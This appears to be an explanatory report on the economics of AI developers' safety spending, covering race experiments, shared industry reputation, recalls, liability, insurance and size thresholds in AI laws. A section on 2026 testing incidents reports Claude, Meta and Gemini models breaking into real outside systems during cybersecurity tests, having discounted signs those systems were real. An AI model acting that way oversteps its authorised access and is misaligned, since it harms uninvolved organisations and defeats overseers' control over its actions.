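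The calculations also depend on AI making only a small difference to each agency's costs. The $2 saving and the $1 safety loss are both small compared with the $72 gap between the cost of a booking and the most anyone would pay. If the chatbot were so good that an agency without it had to close, the agencies would respond to the provider's data in the same way, but the provider would invest a different amount. If a little more safety could drive a rival out of business, an agency's spending on safety might jump.

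Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The cost formula describes errors, such as bad advice about cancelling a booking, that are frequent enough to measure and become rarer at a steady rate as training data grow. Nobody has measured how more training data changes the risk of a disaster that has never happened. An agency could also lose its whole business in such a disaster, and a cost of around $1 per booking can't represent that loss.

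## How do a rival's speed and a rival's failures change a firm's spending on safety?

A developer that delays a launch to make its product safer may lose the market to a faster rival. If the rival's product then has a safety failure, the careful developer may win the rival's customers, or it may lose some of its own because people now trust AI less. Its safety spending therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

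### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more points each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

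The winner could then suffer a setback and lose every point. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, these rules give the following expected points per player. The last column is the share of Unsafe choices that people actually made from the second round on:

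| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a player who is always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Even at the highest risk, a player does well by choosing Unsafe once against a careful rival, because it gets the player the whole prize instead of half, with only an added 10% chance of losing it. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 7 points.

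Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often people chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction.

People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. But 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference could have been due to chance.

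The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing their predictions fail. Among the 338 people in the data, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. If a player who had just chosen Safe would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised this to about 65%. But some pairs may simply have contained two reckless people. When the analysis allowed for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, the figure fell to about 57% and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

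The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

The rules could also produce this effect even if players didn't fear falling behind. A player too far back to win can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earns them more. But a serious failure can ruin a real company that is behind.

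### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. The three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, the closest to the human average of 56%.

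People and models played differently even when their averages were similar. When Pham and colleagues grouped players by their sequences of moves, people appeared in all eleven groups, while most models appeared in only a few. Over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the groups. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's.

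Models also largely behaved as their instructions implied. Describing a model's character as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven may well do better, but their choices are poor evidence of how executives would behave. The same doubt applies to the earlier simulation of six AI companies, where a language model made every company's decisions.

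### What reputation would add to the race

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that competitors in real races care about their reputations, which their experiment leaves out. A winner that suffers a setback loses its points from that race, but nobody remembers the setback afterwards, and the other player gains nothing from it.

Suppose the winner also lost future business after a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, a firm that makes one Unsafe choice against a careful rival gains about 40 points and adds a 10% chance of a setback. To deter that choice, the future business at stake would have to be worth more than 400 points, or four times the prize. At a maximum risk of 10%, it would have to be worth about 45 times the prize. Reputation can therefore restrain a race when failures are likely, but it is a much weaker deterrent when each shortcut is only slightly dangerous.

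A player's best response to a reckless rival also depends on where customers go after a failure. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always chooses Safe can expect 5 points under the original rules, while one who copies the rival can expect 7. If the rules change so that either player can have a setback, and the prize passes to the other player when the winner has one, the Safe player can expect 95 points and the copier 11, so the rival's recklessness becomes a reason to be careful and wait.

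With a maximum risk of 10%, waiting earns 15 points and copying earns 66, so joining the race is still better. Waiting also fails if the rival's customers abandon the product instead of switching. The careful player then gets 5 points even at the highest risk, because it gains none of those customers.

### When one failure hurts the whole industry

Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, analyse the case in which customers blame everyone. They call a firm's trouble after a competitor's accident being "tarred by the same brush", a phrase from earlier research on industries whose firms share a reputation. In their model, a fixed number of identical firms each decide whether to pay for a precaution that prevents accidents completely. A firm without it has an accident with probability P. If j accidents happen, every firm in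 the industry loses

αj²/2 + βj

where α and β measure how strongly the public reacts. Because of the squared term, each accident does more damage than the one before. Baniak and Grajzl justify this with evidence that a major crisis makes people more alert to later problems in the same industry.

If m of the other firms are careless, a firm buys the precaution when its cost, less the compensation it can expect to save, is below

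P(α/2 + β + αPm)

For example, suppose there are ten firms, with P = 10%, α = $4 million and β = $8 million. One accident costs every firm $10 million, and two cost every firm $24 million. The precaution is worth $1 million to a firm if all the others are careful and $1.36 million if all the others are careless. All ten firms buy it when its net cost is below $1 million, and none do when its net cost is above $1.36 million. At $1.18 million, five buy it and five don't, even though the firms are identical.

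A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to be careful, but also a reason to leave the expense to others. When the other nine firms are careful, one firm's precaution saves each of the ten $1 million, but the firm counts only its own saving. It would therefore turn down a $2 million precaution that was worth $10 million to the industry.

In this model, a rival's carelessness makes a firm more careful, whereas players in the race experiment tended to copy an Unsafe opponent. The model's result depends on each accident doing more damage than the last. Baniak and Grajzl reject the opposite assumption because, in their formula, the total damage would eventually start to shrink. But damage could also level off. If the first accident cost every firm $10 million and later ones cost nothing more, the precaution would be worth only $0.39 million to a firm whose nine rivals were all careless, since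 one of them would probably ruin the industry's reputation anyway. The prediction that ChatGPT would draw criticism away from Google assumes something similar.

Firms can also be too careful from society's point of view. If customers who give up on AI tutors are just as happy with human ones, the AI companies' losses are mostly other people's gains. Suppose the precaution costs $0.9 million and prevents $0.3 million of expected harm to victims, and the law doesn't require firms to compensate them. All ten firms buy it, but having it in every firm is worth the cost to society only if at least 6% of the industry's reputational loss is also a loss to society. Since customers usually lose something by switching, too little caution seems more likely than too much.

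### More firms, less reason to be careful

With a fixed number of customers, each firm has less to lose from an accident when there are more firms. If an accident costs the whole industry $100 million, each of ten equal firms loses $10 million, and each of twenty loses $5 million. A precaution that eliminates a 10% risk of that accident is therefore worth $10 million to a monopolist, $1 million to each of ten firms, and $0.5 million to each of twenty.

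In *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, Baniak, Grajzl and Guse (2014) study competition among firms that can't distinguish themselves from their rivals. They find that the number of firms affects how much each spends on precautions, and that under some circumstances society would be better off with fewer firms. In an earlier version, *Products Liability and Competition Policy when Firms Share a Collective Reputation* (Baniak and Grajzl), customers know the industry's average risk but not the risk of any one firm's product. Having fewer firms usually also raises prices, which customers would have to weigh against the extra safety.

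This complicates the entry model, which treats each company's reputation as separate. In the earlier example, the incumbent had $500 million of future business at stake and the newcomer had $20 million. If a failure by the newcomer drove away 2% of everyone's business, the incumbent would lose $10 million and the newcomer $0.4 million. The newcomer would therefore spend at most $40,000 to remove a 10% risk of such a failure, even though removing it would be worth $1 million to the incumbent.

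The incumbent might therefore benefit from giving safety tools to its competitors. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways AI developers could help each other, such as reporting incidents and near-misses, testing each other's models and sharing computing power for safety work. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may discourage them.

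### When customers move to a rival

If customers leave only the company that failed, and all of them go to a competitor, the industry loses no business. The failed company still loses those customers, so it has a strong reason to be careful. As with the competing travel agencies, it may even spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But its competitors gain from its failures, so they have little commercial reason to help prevent them.

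A rival can both gain and lose business from the same failure. Suppose a company loses customers worth $20 million after a safety failure. Customers worth $12 million move to one rival, but the bad publicity costs that rival $5 million of its existing business, so it gains $7 million overall. If only $4 million worth of customers had switched to it, the rival would have lost $1 million and had a reason to help prevent the failure.

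Competitors can gain market share after a firm's safety failure, as Boeing's and Avandia's did. But their sales can still fall if the whole market shrinks fast enough.

The best evidence of harm to a whole industry comes from toys. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) report that American regulators announced 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing still lost a lot of sales. In the 2009 working-paper version, the researchers estimated that these manufacturers sold about 25% fewer toys for babies and young children that Christmas than two years earlier.

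Buyers seem to have concluded that toys similar to the recalled ones were dangerous too. They were not simply avoiding the recalled toys, since many of those had already left the shops. Most of the recalls involved lead paint on toys made in China, where most of the industry manufactured, so buyers had some reason to think that other companies had the same problem.

When a manufacturer recalled one kind of toy, its sales of that kind fell by about 30%, but its sales of other kinds didn't suffer. In the working paper, those other sales were higher than at manufacturers with no recalls. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large companies may have promoted their unaffected toys, or that buyers didn't know which company made which brand.

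Toy sales without the recalls are difficult to estimate because fashions change every Christmas. Freedman and colleagues point out that sales of books stayed flat and sales of video games rose 43%, so a weak economy probably doesn't explain the whole fall in toy sales. They also cite research that found a similar pattern in cars, where sales of the recalled model and of similar-sized cars from other manufacturers fell after a recall.

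When one AI system fails, people may be especially quick to blame AI systems in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, that compared reactions to mistakes by government AI systems and by government employees. Participants generalised more broadly from the AI's mistakes. By this reasoning, if an AI system in one city miscalculates welfare payments, residents of another city will become more suspicious of their own city's AI than they would of its staff if an employee in the first city had made the same mistake.

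The studies don't show whether a user who distrusts one chatbot will switch to another or stop using chatbots. People can't usually choose which system their government uses, and survey opinions about AI don't show whether people would cancel a subscription. A user might trust every chatbot a little less and still move to the one that hasn't failed.

The toy recalls suggest that a failure's effect on rivals depends on whether customers think the rivals share its cause. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice because its developer skipped a test that others perform, customers have a reason to switch. They have less reason to trust a competitor if the cause seems to be the way everyone trains language models. Businesses whose products run on the same provider's model would be in much the same position as the toy companies.

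### Scanners after the radiation overdoses

In late 2009, American newspapers reported that hospitals had given patients too much radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo (2019) used the scandal in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* to study whether bad publicity leads companies to develop safer products.

Galasso and Luo explain in a VoxEU column that fear of radiation might reduce demand for scanners and make research less profitable, or it might make hospitals willing to pay more for safer scanners. To separate the scandal's effect from general trends, they compared changes in patents and approved products for radiation devices with changes for other medical devices over the same period. If patents for both had risen by 10%, for example, they would have attributed none of the rise to the scandal.

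Researchers found that the CT overdose scandal led companies to develop more technology for reducing radiation risk and to release more new products. Companies did this even though the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that users had probably caused the overdoses, according to RAJ Devices' *US FDA blames improper use, not manufacturers, for CT overdoses*. Manufacturers apparently stood to gain from making hospital mistakes less likely, whoever was to blame for the earlier ones.

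Reputation may not explain the whole response. *Online Appendices* (Galasso and Luo, 2020) reports that the regulator took much longer to approve radiation devices after the scandal, so companies may have added safety features partly to satisfy the regulator. Patents and new products also measure invention, so they don't show how many patients avoided an overdose.

AI developers may respond less strongly, because it is much harder to show a customer that one language model is less likely than another to do something dangerous next year. A hospital, by contrast, can compare the radiation doses of two scanners, and a manufacturer can charge more for the one with the lower dose.

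### The testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

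CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed incidents similar to Anthropic's. A customer worried by what Claude had done therefore couldn't be sure that moving to another large developer would avoid the problem. In this respect, the incidents resemble the toy recalls more than a scandal at a single company. The models also entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, and customers seem less likely to leave when a failure harms somebody else.

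The clearest change after the incidents was that developers admitted them publicly. Anthropic also examined why its models had behaved as they did, which can help competitors check their own tests. But we can't tell from disclosure whether a company then spent more on safety, and nobody appears to have compared AI developers' spending before and after the incidents, as Galasso and Luo did for patents.

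Fixing the cause could be cheap or expensive, depending on how a developer defines it. Making sure that a test has no internet connection costs little. Training a model to stop when it sees signs that a simulation is real is harder, and could make the model less useful if it also learns to abandon legitimate work. A company that cares mainly about avoiding another embarrassing disclosure might only disconnect its tests from the internet.

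### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, less than three months after the last of these disclosures, Anthropic's chief executive announced a much more expensive precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

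Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is an example of a developer investing in safety because of what might happen, not in response to a particular failure. Under the repeat-purchase theory, a firm should do this. The incidents could still have influenced the decision by making Anthropic's managers think a serious failure was more likely. Amodei also has some reason to want to seem far-sighted rather than reactive.

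The delay doesn't show that Anthropic was motivated by fear of losing business either, since the company may have been worried about harm to the public or about regulators. Whatever its reason, Anthropic gave rivals six weeks to catch up or pull ahead, a risk that the race experiment suggests competitors are reluctant to take.

The training delay may have little effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect could be larger if other developers also slowed down. In the experiment, players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, but they saw the opponent's choice immediately and had only one rival to watch.

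## Should large developers face stricter safety rules than small ones?

Anthropic chose to delay its next model, but a law could require developers to take such precautions. Legislators would then have to decide whether to cover every developer or only the largest. In the model of market entry, stricter rules for incumbents let newcomers compete with less data, but the users those newcomers win get less safe models.

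A stricter rule for incumbents can leave users less safe. Suppose an incumbent with unlimited data must keep its safety violation to 0.81 or less, and a newcomer with no such limit has 50,000 examples. The newcomer would need 760,000 to compete, so everyone uses the incumbent's model, which has a violation of 0.81. If a regulator tightens the incumbent's limit to 0.64, the newcomer needs only 13,000 examples, every user switches to it, and the violation they face rises to 1. Applying the 0.64 limit to both companies would have given users the safer model, but the newcomer could never have matched the incumbent's performance.

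### Thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also extend these duties to a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users.

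California's SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to determine which rules apply to a developer. A "frontier developer" has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. To satisfy opponents, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds.

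Both states use revenue only to identify large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have covered frontier developers only if their revenue exceeded $50 million. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. This version identifies large developers by what they and their affiliates spent on AI development over 36 months, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

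| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Who has stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million |
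| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised; not law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that spend most on AI development |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals now in Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government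 evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

SB 53's extra duties for large developers mostly concern disclosure. They don't limit how unsafe a model may be, so they affect an incumbent's safety constraint only indirectly. MONITOR and SAFE could set that constraint directly, so it matters more which developers they cover.

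### Which newcomers the thresholds leave out

DeepSeek reports that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Reflection's Beam probably falls between the two thresholds. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, its 11 million chip-hours would total about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

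A revenue threshold leaves out developers with plenty of money but little revenue. Trout reports that xAI had revenue of about $100 million a year at the end of 2024. Three months later it was worth $80 billion and had a supercomputer with 200,000 advanced chips. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI's merger with the social network X in 2025 would probably have brought it above the law's $500 million threshold, but an independent laboratory with the same resources and revenue would stay below it. A threshold based on spending would be more likely to include such a laboratory.

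California's AI Transparency Act, which covers the labelling of AI-made images, video and audio, instead applies to systems with more than a million monthly users, a number ChatGPT reached in five days. A threshold based on users brings a successful newcomer under the rules quickly, but it would leave out a powerful biology model with 20 laboratories as customers.

### Reach, cost and open markets

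The main argument for stricter rules for large developers is that their failures reach more people. If two chatbots each give dangerous advice to one user in a million, the one with 500 million users endangers 500 people, while the one with 50,000 probably endangers nobody. A regulator with few inspectors should start with the larger one. But this reasoning applies only to harms that grow with the number of users. One person could use an obscure model to help make a weapon, and most of the victims would never have used the model.

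Large developers can also afford compliance more easily. An audit that costs $2 million takes 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 20% for one with $10 million. Applying the same rules to both can therefore protect incumbents, even when nobody intends it. The government could reduce the burden on small developers without reducing safety by testing their models at public expense.

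Open markets matter for safety as well as prices, because customers can punish a careless incumbent only if they can switch to another developer. Lighter rules for newcomers help provide that alternative, though they are less necessary where newcomers can compete on price or by specialising. However, a developer with revenue of $490 million, just below the threshold for stricter rules, may put off growing or split up its business to avoid a sudden increase in its duties. Phasing the duties in would reduce this incentive.

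### Small developers with dangerous models

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required safeguards and outside audits, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

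Progress in training methods strengthens this objection. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU's threshold. Legislators can lower a threshold, but perhaps not quickly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier federal bill under which any change to the 10²⁶ threshold would have needed a joint resolution of Congress.

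Computing power is still useful for deciding which models to test first, because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before it exists, but using less of it is a poor reason to exempt all other models.

Small developers may also be too poor to compensate their victims, so safety rules add the most protection where a small firm could do great harm. But strict rules for every small firm would burden many whose models could never cause a disaster. It seems better to apply the same limits on dangerous capabilities to developers of every size, and give small ones cheaper ways to show that they meet them. This would keep out some newcomers that could compete only by being careless.

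### How the law makes reputation work more cheaply

*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2016) argues that disciplining firms through reputation harms both firms and customers, although reputation is sometimes described as an inexpensive substitute for the law. Customers see accidents but not how careful a firm was, and careful firms have accidents too. If customers forgave every accident, firms would have no reason to be careful, so customers have to leave some firms that did nothing wrong.

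Liability provides part of the deterrent, so customers don't have to punish accidents as severely. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts its yearly risk of an accident from 10% to 5%. Without liability, each accident has to cost the developer $20 million in business to make the precaution worthwhile. A developer that takes the precaution then still loses an average of $1 million of business a year to accidents that happen anyway.

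Under strict liability, a developer pays for any accident its product causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. With damages of $8 million per accident, the figures are:

| Legal rule | Saving in damages from being careful, per year | Business each accident must cost | Careful developer's average loss of business per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million | $1 million |
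| Strict liability | $0.4 million | $12 million | $0.6 million |
| Negligence | $0.8 million | $4 million | $0.2 million |

Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. A careful developer pays no damages under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for its accidents, which are half as many as a careless developer's. Ganuza and colleagues also find that negligence reduces the cost of reputation more than strict liability does, but that the law helps less when courts make mistakes. In the example, strict liability gives the stronger incentive if courts misjudge both careful and careless developers more than a third of the time.

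Courts seem likely to make mistakes in AI negligence cases, because they have little experience of what careful development involves. Trout notes that courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a firm with its industry's usual practice. If the whole industry takes the same shortcut, a developer that takes it may look careful.

Negligence law also helps less when a developer can't pay full damages. If a careless newcomer could pay only $2 million, being careful would save it an expected $0.2 million a year in damages. For care to be worthwhile, each accident would still have to cost it $16 million in lost business, and few newcomers have that much to lose.

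The law has to provide most of the deterrent against harming people who aren't customers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

Disclosure rules can also strengthen the effect of reputation by making failures easier to notice. SB 53 does little of this because incident reports go to a state office that publishes only anonymised summaries, so customers can't tell which developer to avoid.

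### What firms learn before launch

Penalties can discourage a firm from finding out how harmful its product is. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The more it investigates, the less likely the product is to succeed. The regulator gives no weight to the firm's profits and can act only after launch, when it can investigate the product, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, and perhaps ban the product without proof.

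Figueroa and colleagues find that under any rules that would lead this regulator to make the best decisions for society, the firm doesn't investigate. When the expected harm is smaller than the product's value to society, the regulator should leave the product on sale unless someone proves it is too harmful. Evidence can then only bring the firm a fine or a ban.

When the expected harm is larger, the regulator should ban the product unless someone shows that it does less harm than feared. The firm has a reason to investigate only if it can keep some of the profit from a product it saves from a ban. But the regulator ignores the firm's profits, so the regulator investigates enough only if it can collect those profits as fines, which would leave the firm with nothing.

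To make the firm investigate, the law has to allow bans without proof and let the firm keep some of its profit. In one numerical example, the product is worth 2 to society before subtracting its harm. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but the rules needed to make it investigate at all would do more damage than good. If the expected harm is 1.65, the rules are worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%, close to the ideal of 43%.

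Competition also leads each firm to investigate less. A firm with no rival spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. When two firms compete for the whole market, neither investigates if luck plays little part in who wins, and each spends 29% if luck matters more. In the second case, the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is about 50%, slightly higher than with a single firm.

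The model suits products that a firm can't easily change once it learns what harm they cause. AI developers can often retrain a system or add a filter, which gives them a further reason to look for problems. In the model, every finding also becomes public, while a real developer might hide bad results.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that whoever can investigate most cheaply should have the main responsibility. An incumbent can probably move some staff to safety testing without endangering its next product, but a newcomer with 30 engineers may not be able to. This is another argument for publicly funding tests of newcomers' models rather than leaving them untested.

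### Liability and the launch date

Liability can also delay a product that would eventually prevent accidents. In *Smart products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2019) model a single company developing self-driving cars, using numbers from the American car market. The company improves its car's safety over time and decides when to launch. Dawid and Muehlheusser vary the share of accident damage the company must pay, starting from a case where it has no more liability than makers of ordinary cars.

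In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, more liability makes cars safer in the long run but less safe at first. The company expects to sell fewer cars and earn less on each, so it invests less in the early years. The car is safest with no extra liability for the first eight years, and it takes 20 years for the car developed under the strictest liability to become the safest. If the company is liable for 29% of the damage, it launches after about seven years, and above that share it never develops the car. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety work so that such a limit would exist, so the 29% is not a forecast.

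A minimum safety standard works faster than liability. Suppose the government wants no more than 10 accidents a year per 100 self-driving cars at launch. Reaching that level takes four years with liability and three with a standard, because the company can't sell any cars until it meets the standard, so it hurries to meet it. The best standard in the model is about 8.5 accidents, which is still worse than the 7.4 for ordinary cars. Once the car meets the standard, the rule has no further effect on its safety.

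These results depend on buyers knowing how safe the car is and bearing part of the damage themselves, so they will pay more for a safer car even if the manufacturer isn't liable. Liability would be more valuable for an AI model that mainly endangers people other than its buyers. The economic model also has no rival company that could take the market during a delay.

Evidence from other products is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and about a third said it had stopped them from introducing new ones. A newcomer whose safety work costs more than an incumbent's could abandon a product that the incumbent would only delay.

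### Insurance for firms with little to lose

Mandatory insurance could make a developer take account of harm it could never pay for. A developer worth $20 million would pay at most $400,000 for a precaution that cut the risk of a $10 billion failure by 2 percentage points. If the developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $40 million, and an insurer that could verify the precaution could lower the premium by about that much. That saving is 100 times the original incentive, but a fifth of the precaution's $200 million value to society.

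The premium might also force the developer to close. At a 5% risk of failure, $2 billion of cover would cost at least $100 million a year, five times what the developer is worth. Closure could be the right result, since the developer would be expected to cause $500 million of harm a year, but it would be wrong if the insurer had greatly overestimated the risk.

If the insurer can't tell whether a developer is careful, insurance can weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions, because they don't lower the premium and the insurer pays for the harm. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risks of individual AI companies, but argues that they can refuse cover to a developer that doesn't take specified precautions. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect the nuclear power stations it covers, and bases its premiums partly on what they find. But nuclear engineers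 have a much better idea of what to inspect than anyone yet has for an AI model.

Trout warns against requiring many AI companies to buy modest cover, perhaps $100 million each, for a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait to learn from claims what the other risks cost. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own, so no outsider would check their safety. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban captives.

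This proposal targets large developers more than poor ones. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, while many startups could not. But Trout concluded that inability to pay wasn't the industry's biggest problem. The race for market share, overconfidence and too little spending on shared safety research seemed at least as important, and these affect rich companies too.

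Insurers may not offer such large policies voluntarily. They told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the insured amount each year, and Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. One solution is a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Its members would have a reason to share safety research and monitor each other, because they would all pay for a disaster. They could also set conditions that favor incumbents and keep newcomers out, so a regulator would need to supervise membership. If developers won't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require insurers to provide the cover jointly.

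Even at 6%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, four times the 2025 revenue that Trout reports for the French developer Mistral. Trout suggests that smaller developers' required cover could grow with their activity. A newcomer could then afford it, but one with few users and a dangerous model would carry very little cover. Basing the requirement on what a model can do in tests would avoid this problem, although some newcomers then couldn't afford to release their most capable models.
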